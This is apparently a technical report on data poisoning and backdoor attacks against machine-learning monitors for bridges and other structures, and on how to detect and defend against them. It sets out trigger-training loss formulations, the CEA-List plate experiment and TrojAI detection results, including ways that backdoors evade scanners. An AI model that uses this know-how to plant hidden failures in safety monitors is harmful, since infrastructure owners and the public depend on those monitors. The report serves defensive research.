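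That limit assumes that the detector accepts every genuine reading. But a shifted detector rejects some of them, so they pull the centre back less. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a cap on false alarms. When the false-alarm rate exceeds the cap, the software reloads a safe earlier state and stops updating for a while. With a cap of 1%, the attacker in the example could move the centre by at most about 5% of a radius.

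Both protections depend on the system continuing to receive genuine, normal readings. An attacker who has permanently replaced a sensor controls all its readings, so no genuine ones correct the baseline. The baseline also goes uncorrected when the bridge deteriorates, because the readings, though genuine, no longer resemble the old ones.

Kloft and Laskov also tested the theory on recorded web traffic, using a window of 250 requests and 20 kinds of attack. The centre moved steadily, at about half the rate of $i/n$, under a rule that replaced the most similar old sample. In the 2012 version of the paper, they say they hold the radius fixed because operators usually set it by hand after looking at alarms, and because a detector that learned its own radius would give an attacker something else to poison. The example of the cracked bridge with the doubled standard deviation shows how much a poisoned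 radius could matter.

### A frequency that falls by 0.002 Hz a month

Suppose the same natural frequency of 2.00 Hz starts to fall by 0.002 Hz a month after a year of steady readings. The cause could be corrosion, a drifting instrument or an attacker who alters the readings. The standard deviation stays at 0.01 Hz, and each month the software compares the average frequency with the alarm level.

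One alarm is set three standard deviations below the mean of the previous 12 months. Those months are on average 6.5 months old, so once the fall has lasted a year their mean is always

$$6.5\times 0.002=0.013\ \text{Hz}$$

above the current value. The alarm needs a gap of more than 0.03 Hz, so it never sounds. During the first year the gap is smaller still. Another alarm uses the original baseline and stays at 1.97 Hz. The frequency reaches exactly that level in month 15 and drops below it in month 16.

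| Month | Frequency (Hz) | Alarm level, previous 12 months (Hz) | Alarm level, original baseline (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 1.970 | 1.970 |
| 12 | 1.976 | 1.959 | 1.970 |
| 16 | 1.968 | 1.951 | 1.970 |
| 24 | 1.952 | 1.935 | 1.970 |
| 60 | 1.880 | 1.863 | 1.970 |

By month 60 the frequency has fallen by 6%, which would mean a stiffness loss of about 12% if the loss were uniform. The rolling alarm still hasn't sounded, and it would miss any steady fall slower than about 0.0046 Hz a month. An alarm that averaged all the data since the start of the original baseline year would sound in month 23, later than the fixed alarm.

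Single readings scatter more than monthly averages, which gives the operator another chance to detect the falling frequency. It sits 1.7 standard deviations above the rolling alarm instead of three. If the scatter is normally distributed, about 4.5% of single readings cross the alarm, against 0.13% on a stable bridge. At one reading an hour, that is about one crossing a day instead of one a month. An operator who counts crossings would notice the increase, but one who dismisses each crossing as noise or loosens the threshold to stop them would miss it.

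The example also assumes somebody has already removed the effect of temperature. Kamali and colleagues cite a five-year study of a curved concrete bridge whose natural frequencies fell by about 6% as the concrete warmed by 70°F (39°C). For a 2 Hz frequency, that is 0.12 Hz, sixty times the monthly fall in the example. If the software keeps refitting its temperature correction to recent data, the correction can remove the monthly fall along with the temperature effect.

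A retraining policy should therefore let the model adapt to new data while keeping the original reference. A rolling detector is useful for sudden changes, and a second alarm can compare each new baseline with the first. Some changes are legitimate, such as the retrofit of the KW51 railway bridge, after which a monitor that kept its old baseline would have kept raising alarms. After such a change, an engineer should approve a new baseline based on an inspection and record the reason. The software shouldn't replace the baseline just because a year has passed.

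### Experiments on industrial monitors

No published experiment appears to poison the training data or baseline of a structural monitoring model to cause a general or targeted error. Champneys and colleagues define a "training attack" as adding adversarial examples to the training data, but their demonstrations alter the inputs to a trained model. CEA-List's attack on a structural monitoring system used a backdoor instead. The closest evidence comes from industrial plants, where cyberattack detectors also use autoencoders to learn normal sensor readings.

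Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, studied detectors that operators retrain regularly on data that raised no alarm. Retraining has a good reason: they cite a case in which changes over time made a detector trained on old data useless at the same test plant. Their attacker knows the model, controls one or more sensors and wants a later, larger falsification to go unnoticed. In simplified notation, the attacker looks for poison $P$ that solves

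$$\min_{P} L(x_a,w_P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(P)\le\tau,\; g(V)\le\tau$$

where $w_P$ stands for the weights after retraining on the poison, $x_a$ is the later falsification and $L$ the detector's error on it. The score $g$ must stay below the alarm threshold $\tau$ both for the poison and for normal validation data $V$. An attack that makes the detector raise alarms on normal data would give itself away.

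Kravchik and colleagues tried two ways of finding such poison on synthetic data, on data from a real test plant and in a simulation of a chemical process. They report that both can work. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) puts more emphasis on the detector's resilience. The researchers tested ten attacks recorded at a water-treatment test plant. Large falsifications made poisoning impossible, so they made the falsifications smaller. Even then they found the detector highly resilient, and for three attacks, adding two related sensors prevented poisoning completely. They conclude that even a long optimisation can't make such a detector accept a significant anomaly without causing false alarms on normal data.

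The two papers are compatible if poisoning can hide modest changes but not large ones. This isn't very reassuring for a bridge, because damage can change a natural frequency by less than the weather does, so an attacker may only need to hide a modest change. A plant's controllers also react to false readings, which can make poisoning easier to detect, whereas a bridge doesn't react to its monitor. However, if the monitor's model is retrained once a year, an attack may take years, and an outsider might lose access in that time, though a dishonest owner wouldn't.

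The papers also differ on how much extra sensors help. Kravchik and colleagues expect redundant sensors to protect against faults but not against a targeted attack, because sensors in the same place usually share the same protection and supplier. The three blocked attacks show that related sensors can help when the attacker does not tamper with them. An independent sensor, with a different supplier and its own data link, is therefore more useful than a duplicate.

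### Protecting the baseline without deleting damage

A frozen reference baseline only helps if nobody can replace it unnoticed. Dahme proposes giving every recording and its label a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if the data change. The software combines these into one fingerprint for the whole dataset, which the person responsible signs. Before training, the software recalculates the dataset's fingerprint and stops if it doesn't match the signed one. Even one altered label causes a mismatch. Dahme also recommends signatures that should resist future quantum computers, because training records may matter for a decade or more and bridges last even longer.

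Like the tags on sensor readings, a record of where data came from and who changed them (their provenance) doesn't prove that the data were true. If the owner chose a baseline period after the crack had opened, the fingerprint will still match. But an investigator can use the record to see which data the model learned from and who approved them.

Engineers can check each update against test readings kept out of the training data. In the falling-frequency example, an engineer could store a reading of 1.96 Hz, which the original alarm detects. The rolling alarm stops detecting it in month 12, when its level falls to 1.959 Hz. Rejecting any retrained model that fails an old test would therefore reveal the problem four months before the fixed alarm sounds. On a real bridge, the test readings would probably have to come from simulated damage and would be only as good as the simulation.

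Robust statistics limit the effect of a few bad readings. The median replaces the mean, and the median distance from it, multiplied by 1.48, replaces the standard deviation. For the bridge whose crack lowers the frequency to 1.96 Hz, with normally distributed scatter, the alarm levels are:

| Months with the crack, out of 12 | Alarm from mean and standard deviation (Hz) | Alarm from robust statistics (Hz) |
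|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.970 | 1.970 |
| 1 | 1.952 | 1.965 |
| 3 | 1.930 | 1.949 |

One corrupted month makes the ordinary alarm miss the crack. The robust alarm still detects it, but both alarms miss it when three months are corrupted. Robust statistics wouldn't protect the rolling alarm either, because no month stands out from its neighbours when the values fall steadily.

*Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) presents a defence for linear regression with a proven upper limit on the effect of poisoning. The defence was tested on health, loan and property data. It may be relevant to bridges because engineers often use regression to remove the effect of temperature.

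Influence checks measure how much a model depends on particular training data. The simplest version leaves out one batch, retrains the model and compares the results. It would find a single month that moved the alarm a long way, but in the falling-frequency example no month moves the 12-month mean by more than 0.001 Hz. Leaving out whole years, or everything from one sensor, would be more informative. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, instead look for signs of poisoning in the second derivatives of the trained network's response to changes in the input. They report patterns that appear after poisoning in both simple regression and deep networks, but describe their detection algorithms as preliminary.

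A serious problem with removing unusual data is that damage is unusual too. If 2% of a classifier's training examples show damage and a robust method discards the most unusual 5%, it could discard every example of damage, which is the result an attacker would want. For a novelty detector, leaving damage out of the baseline is correct, as long as the software still scores those readings and somebody sees the result. The danger is that a cleaning step deletes the readings before the software scores them.

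Rare but healthy conditions cause the opposite problem. A robust baseline that excluded the few days when frost raised KW51's frequencies would produce false alarms every winter, and an operator who got used to them might ignore a real alarm. The monitoring system therefore needs to store rejected readings separately, with the temperature and the reason for rejection, and an engineer needs to review them when they start to accumulate.

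## Backdoors: models that fail only on a chosen signal

A monitor with a backdoor gives right answers about ordinary readings and errs only when a trigger is present, which the attacker chose before or during training. Tests on known cases can therefore miss a backdoor, though enough of them may reveal a poisoned baseline, because it causes wrong answers about ordinary readings.

An adversarial input can look like a backdoor trigger, but the attacker finds it after somebody has trained the model honestly, by searching for a change that deceives the model. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the change first and trains the model to respond to it, so there is nothing left to calculate at the time of the attack.

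Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) found that planted backdoors and accidental weaknesses are hard to tell apart in practice. Their paper, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, is the final report of TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. If a small patch on an image makes a classifier fail, the failure alone doesn't show whether somebody planted the weakness. A network that always misclassifies one category may also just be badly trained.

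The term "backdoor" applies only to models. In *SenTrojan* (2026), the hidden trigger acts on a sensor's analogue hardware, so replacing the model would not remove it.

### How training plants a backdoor

The method goes back to *BadNets*, which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg published in 2017. They built image classifiers that did well on test data but mislabelled stop signs that carried a simple visual mark. The backdoor could survive retraining for a new task.

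To add such a mark to an image $x$, the attacker replaces some of its pixels:

$$x'_{ij}=(1-M_{ij})\,x_{ij}+M_{ij}\,T_{ij}$$

The mask $M$ is 1 where the trigger covers the image and 0 elsewhere, and $T$ is the trigger's pattern. Training then minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{clean}}}L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\mathbb{E}_{x'\in D_{\text{trigger}}}L\big(f_\theta(x'),t\big)$$

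The clean part of the loss is low when the network $f_\theta$ gives ordinary images their correct label $y$, and the triggered part is low when it gives every marked image the attacker's label $t$. A large network can usually do both, because the two parts never require different labels for the same image.

An attacker who can't change the training software can do much the same damage by adding mislabelled examples that contain a trigger to the training data. *Physics-Constrained Backdoor Attacks on Power System Fault Localization* (2022) tested this on a network that identifies which of 86 places in a power grid has a fault. The trigger altered a single input value. With 2 to 10% of the training data poisoned, the network assigned most test cases containing the trigger to the same wrong place but stayed accurate on clean data.

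Networks that estimate a quantity, such as the size of a structural defect, instead of choosing a class are also vulnerable to backdoors. In *Backdoor Attack and Defense for Deep Regression* (2021), 2,000 mislabelled training samples gave an attack success rate of 97.0%, and 4,000 gave 98.2%. One version of the attack also used 8,000 correctly labelled samples to keep the backdoor from spreading to nearby inputs.

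### Why accuracy tests miss it

An ordinary test set contains no triggers, so it can't show how the model behaves when one is present. Even if a few triggers appeared by chance, the resulting errors would barely lower the overall accuracy. Testing on more of the same data doesn't help, because the tester would have to add the trigger on purpose, and only the attacker knows what it is.

A backdoor can succeed while barely changing a model's error on unaltered data. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) studies a model that several parties train together, one of them dishonest. The backdoor succeeded in 94.9% of cases on average. On unaltered data, the model's typical error was 16.86, compared with 16.59 after honest training. This difference is smaller than the 0.84 by which the error after honest training varied between runs.

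The trigger in that experiment was a very low reading from one temperature sensor, which the model already associated with a cool engine far from failure. Poisoning the training data only exaggerated this sensible response, so the paper found no abnormally large weight updates for a defence to flag. A structural model could have the same weakness wherever one measurement is already good evidence that the structure is healthy.

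### The CEA-List experiment

CEA-List used both digital marks and a physical object as triggers in its backdoor attack on a structural monitoring model. Its researchers fitted a metal plate with a ring of piezoelectric sensors, which convert strain into voltage, and used guided waves to look for defects. They presented the method in slides titled *Deceiving Defect Detection* in September 2025, and the institute published a shorter account in June 2026.

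Their network takes an image for each measurement and estimates the defect's position $(x,y)$ and radius $r$. They trained it on 1,810 simulated samples and 272 experimental ones, which the slides write as 68×4. The loss adds the squared error in position to the squared error in radius:

$$L=L_{\text{loc}}+\beta L_{\text{rad}}$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the radius. Without a backdoor, the network's average error in radius was 1.51 mm.

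The researchers designed the attack to push the estimated radius below 1 mm, where the owner wouldn't have to act. They made a triggered version of each dataset, the same size as the original, and kept the true position in every sample but changed the radius to zero. An operator would see a defect reported in the right place but have no reason to send anyone to it.

A static digital trigger, which is the same in every image, succeeded in 98.2% of cases, and a dynamic one, which varies between images, succeeded in 85.7%. On clean images, the poisoned models were about as accurate as the unpoisoned model.

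#### An object on the plate

A digital mark replaces a few pixels and leaves the rest of the image alone. An object on a plate scatters the same waves as the defect does, so each changes how the other appears in the measurement. When the researchers trained on such data, the clean and triggered samples conflicted over the defect's position. They solved this by dropping position from the triggered part of the loss:

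$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[L_{\text{loc}}+\beta L_{\text{rad}}\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{D'}\big[\beta L_{\text{rad}}\big]$$

Here $D$ is the clean data, $D'$ the triggered data and $\gamma$ the weight of the triggered part.

With the object in place, the network underestimated the radius of every defect, but only 51.8% of the estimates fell below 1 mm. The attack worked when the object and the defect were both far enough from the sensor ring, but failed when one hid the other. The researchers conclude that someone who knew where to put the object could succeed much more often.

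Not every attacker can position the trigger object to suit the defect. A contractor hiding a known bad weld can, but a supplier's employee who plants a backdoor for later use doesn't know where the next crack will open. Because the backdoor's success depends on position, repeating a measurement may not help the operator. With the same defect and the same object in the same place, ten measurements may all fail, whereas if success were random, at least one of the ten would almost certainly give a correct warning.

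Other physical backdoors are just as sensitive to changes in the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) used real objects as triggers to deceive face recognition, and the success rate fell as one of them, a black earring, moved off the face. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) found more generally that a fixed trigger loses much of its effect when its position or appearance differs from that in the training images.

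A backdoor may have another drawback for the attacker, because it can make the model less accurate on clean data. In the slides' table of results, the error in radius rises from 1.51 mm for the clean model to as much as 2.06 mm with a backdoor, 36% more, while the error in position hardly changes. The researchers call the loss of accuracy slight. A buyer might well notice it by comparing the model with an honestly trained one, but most buyers wouldn't have one.

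#### From 51.8% to over 80%

The June 2026 account reports a higher success rate for the physical trigger, at more than 80%, and a rate of more than 90% for digital triggers. CEA-List says it has "further consolidated" the results since the workshop and intends to submit a paper, but no full paper appears to have come out yet. Neither account explains the increase. The slides proposed an optimisation method that automatically balances the clean and triggered parts of the loss, but CEA-List has not said whether it used this method.

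The earlier figures also seem to rest on few tests. All three percentages match whole numbers of successes out of 56 (55, 48 and 29), which would be four versions each of 14 of the 68 measurements. They also match whole numbers out of the full 272 experimental samples, though some of those were used for training. If there were 56 independent tests, the margin of error on 51.8% would be about 13 percentage points either way. It would be wider if the four versions of each measurement resemble one another.

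Neither account has the standing of a reviewed paper. The Workshop on Machine Learning Security's *Adversarial Threats on Real Life Learning Systems* (2025) prioritised published work but also accepted talks based on a 300-word abstract, with preliminary results if available. One of its two organisers was a CEA researcher, and the workshop and the experiment both drew on the European project KINAITICS.

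### How many defects the clean model would miss

The attack counts as successful when the estimate falls below 1 mm, yet the clean model's average error is 1.51 mm. Some defects would therefore fall below the threshold with no trigger at all. How many depends on their size. If the errors follow a normal distribution and are equally large for all defects, an average error of 1.51 mm means a standard deviation of

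$$1.51\times\sqrt{\pi/2}\approx 1.89\ \text{mm}$$

and the clean model would miss the following shares.

| True radius | Defects estimated at under 1 mm without a trigger |
|---|---|
| 2 mm | 30% |
| 3 mm | 15% |
| 5 mm | 2% |

If the plate's defects had a radius of about 5 mm, nearly all of the 51.8% would be the attacker's doing. If they were nearer 2 mm, more than half of it could be ordinary error. The clearest measure would be the share of defects that the clean model sizes above 1 mm and the triggered model sizes below it. A clean miss rate of $b$ and an attack success rate of $a$ give an estimate of that share, as long as the trigger doesn't rescue any defect that the clean model would have missed:

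$$\frac{a-b}{1-b}$$

For 3 mm defects this comes to about 44%. This doubt applies less to the digital results, because even with a miss rate of 30%, the attack would still account for most of a 98.2% success rate.

Even without an attacker, a model whose typical error is larger than the repair threshold can't reliably identify which small defects need attention.

### The attacker and the structure

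The set-up suggests an attacker who trains the model, because half of the training data carried the trigger. An outsider who could slip in a few bad files would control a much smaller share. The power-grid experiment needed triggers in 10% or less of its training data, but its trigger was an altered number and didn't have to survive being carried through metal by a wave.

The changed loss also suggests an attacker who controls training, because leaving position out of the loss requires control of the training software. Someone who can only alter data has to give each triggered sample some position, and ordinary training will penalise the network for missing it. This applies only to the physical trigger, since the digital attacks used the ordinary loss. It doesn't prove that a weaker attacker would fail, because the experiment didn't test one.

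The structure was a plate in a laboratory, so the result applies most directly to local monitoring of metal parts with guided waves. It applies much less to a bridge whose monitor uses natural frequencies. If a 10-tonne lorry lowers the frequency of a 500-tonne span by only about 1%, a 10 kg object lowers it by about 0.001%, which no monitor could distinguish from the effects of weather. A trigger on such a bridge would have to act on one sensor or be large enough for people to see.

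CEA-List claims that its work is the first experimental demonstration of its kind worldwide. This can only be true within structural monitoring, because the face-recognition study had already used physical triggers in 2020. *An Illumination Based Backdoor Attack Against Crack Detection Systems* also covers a closely related subject, with light as the trigger and laser welds as the target.

### Working backwards to the trigger

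A buyer who receives a finished model can search it for a trigger. Wang and colleagues introduced the best-known method, Neural Cleanse, in 2019. For each class $k$, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the model give that answer to everything:

$$\min_{M,T}\;\sum_{x}L\big(f((1-M)\odot x+M\odot T),\,k\big)+\lambda\sum_{i,j}|M_{ij}|$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on mask size. The defender needs the model and some clean examples, but no triggered ones.

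The search relies on what *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) calls a shortcut. If a backdoor works on any input, the trigger alone makes the model classify every kind of damage as "healthy", whereas a clean model requires a large change to the input. Suppose a classifier has five states, and the smallest patches that move all inputs into each state cover 210, 190, 14, 205 and 220 pixels. The state that needs only 14 pixels is suspect. The defender can then retrain the model on examples that carry the reconstructed patch and the correct labels, so that it stops responding to the patch.

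The search takes more computation as the number of classes grows, but this is a minor problem for a structural model. Having too few classes is a bigger problem. If a detector outputs only "damaged" or "healthy", the defender has just two patches to compare, and one may be smaller simply because that output is easier to produce.

A model that estimates a radius has no classes, so the attacker could have picked any value as the target. *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) extends Neural Cleanse to such models, which requires estimating the target value during the search. The CEA-List team made its own adaptation and reports that it is relatively easy to tell whether a model was poisoned with a digital trigger, "albeit under strong assumptions". For example, a defender who assumed that the attacker wanted a radius of zero would have a much easier search than one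 who had to consider every radius.

The team makes no such claim for the object on the plate. A search over pixels may return a pattern that no object could produce, and it may miss an object whose effect depends on where the defect is. A better search would simulate how objects scatter waves and consider only the patterns they can produce. One TrojAI method does something comparable for camera images, restricting its search to polygon-shaped patches because people can stick those on real things.

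### What TrojAI found in 19,264 models

TrojAI tested detection on a far larger scale. Its evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and research teams submitted software to identify the backdoored ones. The models' tasks included image recognition, language, games and cybersecurity, but not structural monitoring.

Weight analysis and trigger inversion performed best. Weight analysis checks a model's weights for statistical anomalies without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, provided the defender has similar models for reference. Trigger inversion, the family that includes Neural Cleanse, requires much more computation, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach.

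They measure detectors by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5. In one round of image classifiers, three teams' inversion methods scored 0.61, 0.90 and 0.93. In two rounds of object detection, the best inversion method scored 0.96 and 0.93. Older scanners, including Neural Cleanse, would have needed about 50 hours for each object-detection model, but the time limit was 10 minutes.

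These scores come from collections in which half the models had a backdoor. If only one monitoring model in a thousand had one, and a detector caught 90% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of clean models, fewer than one in a hundred flagged models would be backdoored. An alarm would give a buyer reason to investigate, but hardly grounds to accuse a supplier.

False positives were a persistent problem in the programme too. Reese and colleagues found "natural" trojans in clean models that had learned misleading shortcuts, such as linking cows with grass. An attacker can exploit a natural trojan just as well as a planted one, so finding it is still useful. A structural model could learn a similar shortcut if, for example, all its recordings of damage came from cold days.

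#### When the detectors fail

Trigger inversion assumes a small, consistent trigger, and it works poorly when several triggers lead to the same answer. Attackers can also train backdoors to evade it. Researchers in the programme designed one such training method, GRASP, which gets past gradient-based searches.

Detectors tuned on one kind of task also often failed on another, and many were very sensitive to the settings the evaluators had used to train the models, such as the learning rate. Nobody has a collection of clean and backdoored bridge monitors on which to tune a detector, so the TrojAI scores probably overstate how well detectors would work in this field.

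A weak backdoor, such as one whose trigger works only about half the time, may be harder to detect. The programme tested this on language models. For question answering, detectors did almost as well on weak backdoors as on strong ones, with a median loss in AUC of less than 0.05. In another round, four detectors that had been perfect on strong backdoors did worse on weak ones, and the worst did roughly no better than guessing. That round included only 12 models with weak backdoors.

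### Removing a backdoor, or refusing the input

Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as unsolved. Methods can weaken a backdoor, but the defender can't be certain that nothing remains. The programme scored them by fidelity:

$$\frac{S_{\text{before}}-S_{\text{after}}}{S_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}$$

where $S$ is the attack's success rate and $A$ the accuracy on clean data. A method that destroys the backdoor along with the model's usefulness gets a low score.

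On image classifiers, pruning weights reduced the attack's success rate to 24% but also cut the accuracy of clean models to 51%, for a fidelity of 0.52. The best method in the same comparison used a separate network to correct the classifier's internal values as each image was processed. It reduced the attack's success rate to 7% and kept accuracy at 96% or more, though the source report gives its fidelity as both 0.94 and 0.97. This network was trained on 288 classifiers, half of them backdoored, and no such collection exists for structural monitoring.

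An owner who doubts a model can sometimes retrain it. One method from the programme, SEAM, first trains the model on clean data with random labels until it loses both its task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with a small set of correct labels. For the plate, those labels would have to come from defects whose size someone had measured independently, not from a supplier who may have planted the backdoor.

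Another option is to leave the model unchanged and reject suspicious inputs. Some TrojAI methods compare the model's response to each new input with its usual responses to clean data, and withhold the prediction when they differ too much. In structural monitoring, an object that somebody fixes to a plate is also a change from the baseline. A novelty detector that another firm trained on data from the same sensors might therefore raise an alarm even while the main model reports a harmless defect, and an inspector sent to check could find the object. The detector would miss an object that was already there when the engineers recorded the baseline.

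## How an attacker could reach the training pipeline

The researchers at CEA-List who planted a backdoor in a model for a metal plate controlled every step of its training. On a working bridge, different organisations usually handle those steps. The West Virginia Department of Transportation's *West Virginia Structural Health Monitoring Project Implementation Report* (2025) describes one such arrangement, on a cable-stayed bridge with 57 wireless sensors. The state owns and operates the bridge, and it paid a consultant to help plan the system, install it and monitor the data. Contract costs were $400,000 of the $812,000 budget. The alarms run on a vendor's online platform, and a nearby university analyses the recordings and will use them to train students.

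The alarms on that bridge compare readings with fixed thresholds, and the state plans to add AI-based analytics only where they bring measurable benefits. A deep-learning monitor would also involve a model developer and probably someone to label the data. The model's training pipeline consists of all the steps from collecting data to releasing and retraining the model.

The table lists what each party could change. Its last column shows whether each route has been demonstrated on a structural monitoring model, documented in other machine learning or operational technology (OT, the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment), or only hypothesised.

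| Party | What it could change | What might reveal the change | Control that fits | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor installer | A sensor's position or calibration while engineers record the baseline | Disagreement with neighbouring sensors or older surveys | Acceptance test by another firm | Hypothesised |
| Telecoms or cloud provider | Readings in transit or in storage | Authentication tags or file fingerprints that don't match | Keys that the provider doesn't hold, and a copy of the recordings elsewhere | Documented elsewhere: experiments on live readings in building automation |
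| Asset owner | The baseline period, the alarm threshold and the choice of recordings to keep | An independent inspection that contradicts the monitor | A copy for the road authority and a log that the owner can't edit | Hypothesised |
| Labelling or inspection contractor | Labels and reported damage | A second opinion on the same examples | Blind relabelling of a sample | Documented elsewhere: experiments on vehicle sounds |
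| Model developer | Training data, code and weights | A backdoor scan, or a rebuilt model that behaves differently | Confidential audit and independent retraining | Shown on SHM: a laboratory plate |
| Integrator | Software packages, the model file and the link to the alarms | A bad signature, or answers that differ from those of the developer's copy | Signed releases and stored test recordings | Documented elsewhere: real attacks on AI supply chains |
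| Whoever approves retraining | The data accepted as normal and the version in use | Old test cases that the new model misses | Two approvals and a way back to the previous version | Documented elsewhere: experiments on industrial monitors |

### Installation and data links

In West Virginia, installers fitted nearly all of the system in five days in November 2024, working at night to limit traffic disruption. If an installer mounts or calibrates a sensor wrongly, the error becomes part of the baseline, and later comparisons with that baseline won't reveal it.

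Older measurements can help expose a falsified baseline. The project team compared the natural frequencies of 20 cables with surveys from 2018 and 2022, for which another firm had shaken the cables by hand. Nineteen frequencies were within 2% of the earlier average. The twentieth had fallen 4.5%, from 1.54 to 1.47 Hz, on a cable that inspectors had already found badly distorted. An attacker who wanted to hide that drop by falsifying the new baseline would have had to alter the old reports too. An owner therefore gains some security by keeping past surveys outside the monitoring platform.

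The sensors' batteries last up to eight years, so the equipment can go a long time without a visit. Bridges last much longer. *Roadmap*, a survey of artificial intelligence in structural monitoring (Laflamme, Blasch and colleagues, 2026), cites a count in which 42% of about 617,000 US bridges were over 50 years old. Running a monitor for 50 years on eight-year batteries would take about six battery replacements. Each replacement gives somebody access to the sensors, and a new type of sensor may require a new baseline. The vendor may also close or stop issuing security updates during that time, so the owner needs its own copies of the recordings and encryption keys.

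Firewalls can limit who reaches unattended equipment over a network. Georgia CEO's *Georgia DOT Wins National Award for Cybersecurity Initiative to Protect Traffic Systems* (2025) reports that Georgia's transport department has installed firewalled routers across the state to protect more than 8,000 connected devices. These routers don't stop a person with a key to the cabinet, or a supplier whose account is allowed through the firewall.

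Laflamme and colleagues note that owners often prefer to process signals off site because of the cost of computing at the sensor. The readings then cross other companies' networks and sit on their servers. *Cybersecurity Assurance via AI-Driven Digital Twins for Transportation Safety*, a project record from the US Transportation Research Board, claims that many working monitoring systems lack robust protection for their data. The claim serves as the rationale for a $96,000 research project and does not come from a survey.

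That project, due to finish in September 2026, aims to detect spoofing, replay and delay by comparing live readings with the responses expected from a simplified model of the structure. If engineers fit the expected responses to recordings from the cloud account that also holds the live readings, the comparison is not independent, because an intruder who controls the account could change both.

### Thresholds and labels

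The West Virginia system has two alarm levels, set 10% and 50% beyond the most extreme readings from the baseline period. Installation was substantially complete on 22 November 2024 and the project period ended on 1 March 2025, which left at most 14 weeks for the baseline, nearly all in winter. The West Virginia Department of Transportation acknowledges that baseline data are limited and that thresholds usually need adjusting later.

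If a system sets its alarm limits from extreme values, a single reading can change them greatly. Suppose a joint's largest genuine movement during the baseline period is 10 mm, so the alarms sound at 11 and 15 mm. One false reading of 20 mm would raise those limits to 22 and 30 mm, so an attacker would need access only once. An engineer who checks the few largest readings before setting the limits would probably notice the false one. There is no sign that anyone tampered with the West Virginia baseline.

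Later changes are harder to notice because adjusting thresholds is routine. For example, the project team lowered one sensor's threshold by hand to time the warning emails, which took five minutes on average to arrive. Someone who can make that change can usually also raise a threshold to suppress warnings. The log should record who made each change and why, and someone outside the team should read it.

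To save power, the West Virginia sensors record in high resolution only when a reading crosses a threshold. Whoever sets that threshold therefore decides which events will be available as detailed data for training future models.

Labels usually come from a few people, because damage is rare and recognising it takes expertise. A few dozen wrong labels may be enough to hide a rare class, as in the vehicle-sound experiment. Blind relabelling can catch large changes. If 20 of 1,000 labels are false and a second inspector rechecks 100 at random, the chance of finding at least one false label is about 88%. With only five false labels, it falls to 41%. A random check is weak against a contractor who wants to hide one bad weld, so the owner should have another firm inspect the most critical joints regardless of their labels.

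### Models and data from other people

According to Reese and colleagues, the TrojAI programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations get models from vendors or public repositories, or adapt an existing one, and can see little or nothing of the original training. They consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all this outside material.

Structural monitoring depends on outside material because labelled damage data are scarce. Many researchers train on the same few public datasets, but Laflamme and colleagues report that the field has no common standard for formatting and maintaining public data. Two laboratories could hold different copies of a benchmark without knowing it. An attacker who altered a popular copy might affect many models, although anyone with an older copy could expose the change. This attack is hypothetical for structural data. Publishers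 could make the attack much harder by releasing a digitally signed fingerprint with every dataset.

Simulated data don't come from sensors that an attacker could spoof, but they depend on numbers that somebody chooses. The first numerical model of the West Virginia bridge assumed that cracking had reduced one pier's stiffness by 30%. The engineers restored the full value after some of the predicted vibrations did not appear in the measurements. If a developer had trained a classifier on simulations from the first version, that assumption would have affected every example.

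Comparing a simulation with measurements reveals only some errors. In West Virginia, the first predicted frequency, 0.306 Hz, was close to the measured 0.302 Hz, but the engineers couldn't check another mode because it involved a pier without a suitable sensor. Unlike recordings of past traffic, simulated data can be regenerated, so an auditor can have a second team run the same software with the same settings and random seed and compare the results.

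#### The developer and the integrator

The developer has the broadest access, and experimenters have demonstrated only this route on a structural monitoring model. CEA-List's test shows what a dishonest developer could do but not how an outsider could reach the training pipeline. Yang and colleagues altered the inputs to an already trained model, so the accuracy losses they measured on a model bridge are not evidence for this route.

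Signing a model doesn't protect the owner from a malicious developer, who can sign a version with a backdoor. A contract can instead require the developer to deposit the training data, code and settings with an auditor, who keeps them confidential and retrains the model. Even without tampering, two training runs rarely produce identical weights, so the auditor has to compare how the models behave on the same recordings. This comparison could miss a backdoor if none of the recordings contain its trigger. If the attacker planted the backdoor through the training data, the retrained model would have it too.

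An integrator installs the model, adds the software packages it needs and connects it to the alarms. A signature helps at this stage because the computer can refuse any file that has changed since the developer signed it. Georgia Tech describes a stronger form for electrical utilities, GridTrust, which protects software updates by combining cryptography with the digital fingerprint of an individual chip. The researchers tested it in a working municipal substation. The method may not transfer easily to a battery-powered bridge sensor, which has less computing power to spare.

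The owner can also keep a set of recordings and the outputs that the developer's copy of the model produced from them. If the installed copy produces different outputs from the same recordings, somebody has changed the model, a package or the settings. This test can catch a change to the package that prepares the readings, which a signature on the model file alone would miss. The test would miss a change after the model, such as a broken link to the alarms, unless it runs all the way to the engineer's screen.

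### Retraining and owners without security staff

Retraining gives an attacker another chance to reach the pipeline after the owner has accepted the model. If the supplier collects the new data, trains the new version and approves it, one stolen account may be enough to replace a working model. The permissions to add data, change labels, start training and release a version should therefore belong to different accounts, and a supplier's access should expire when the job ends.

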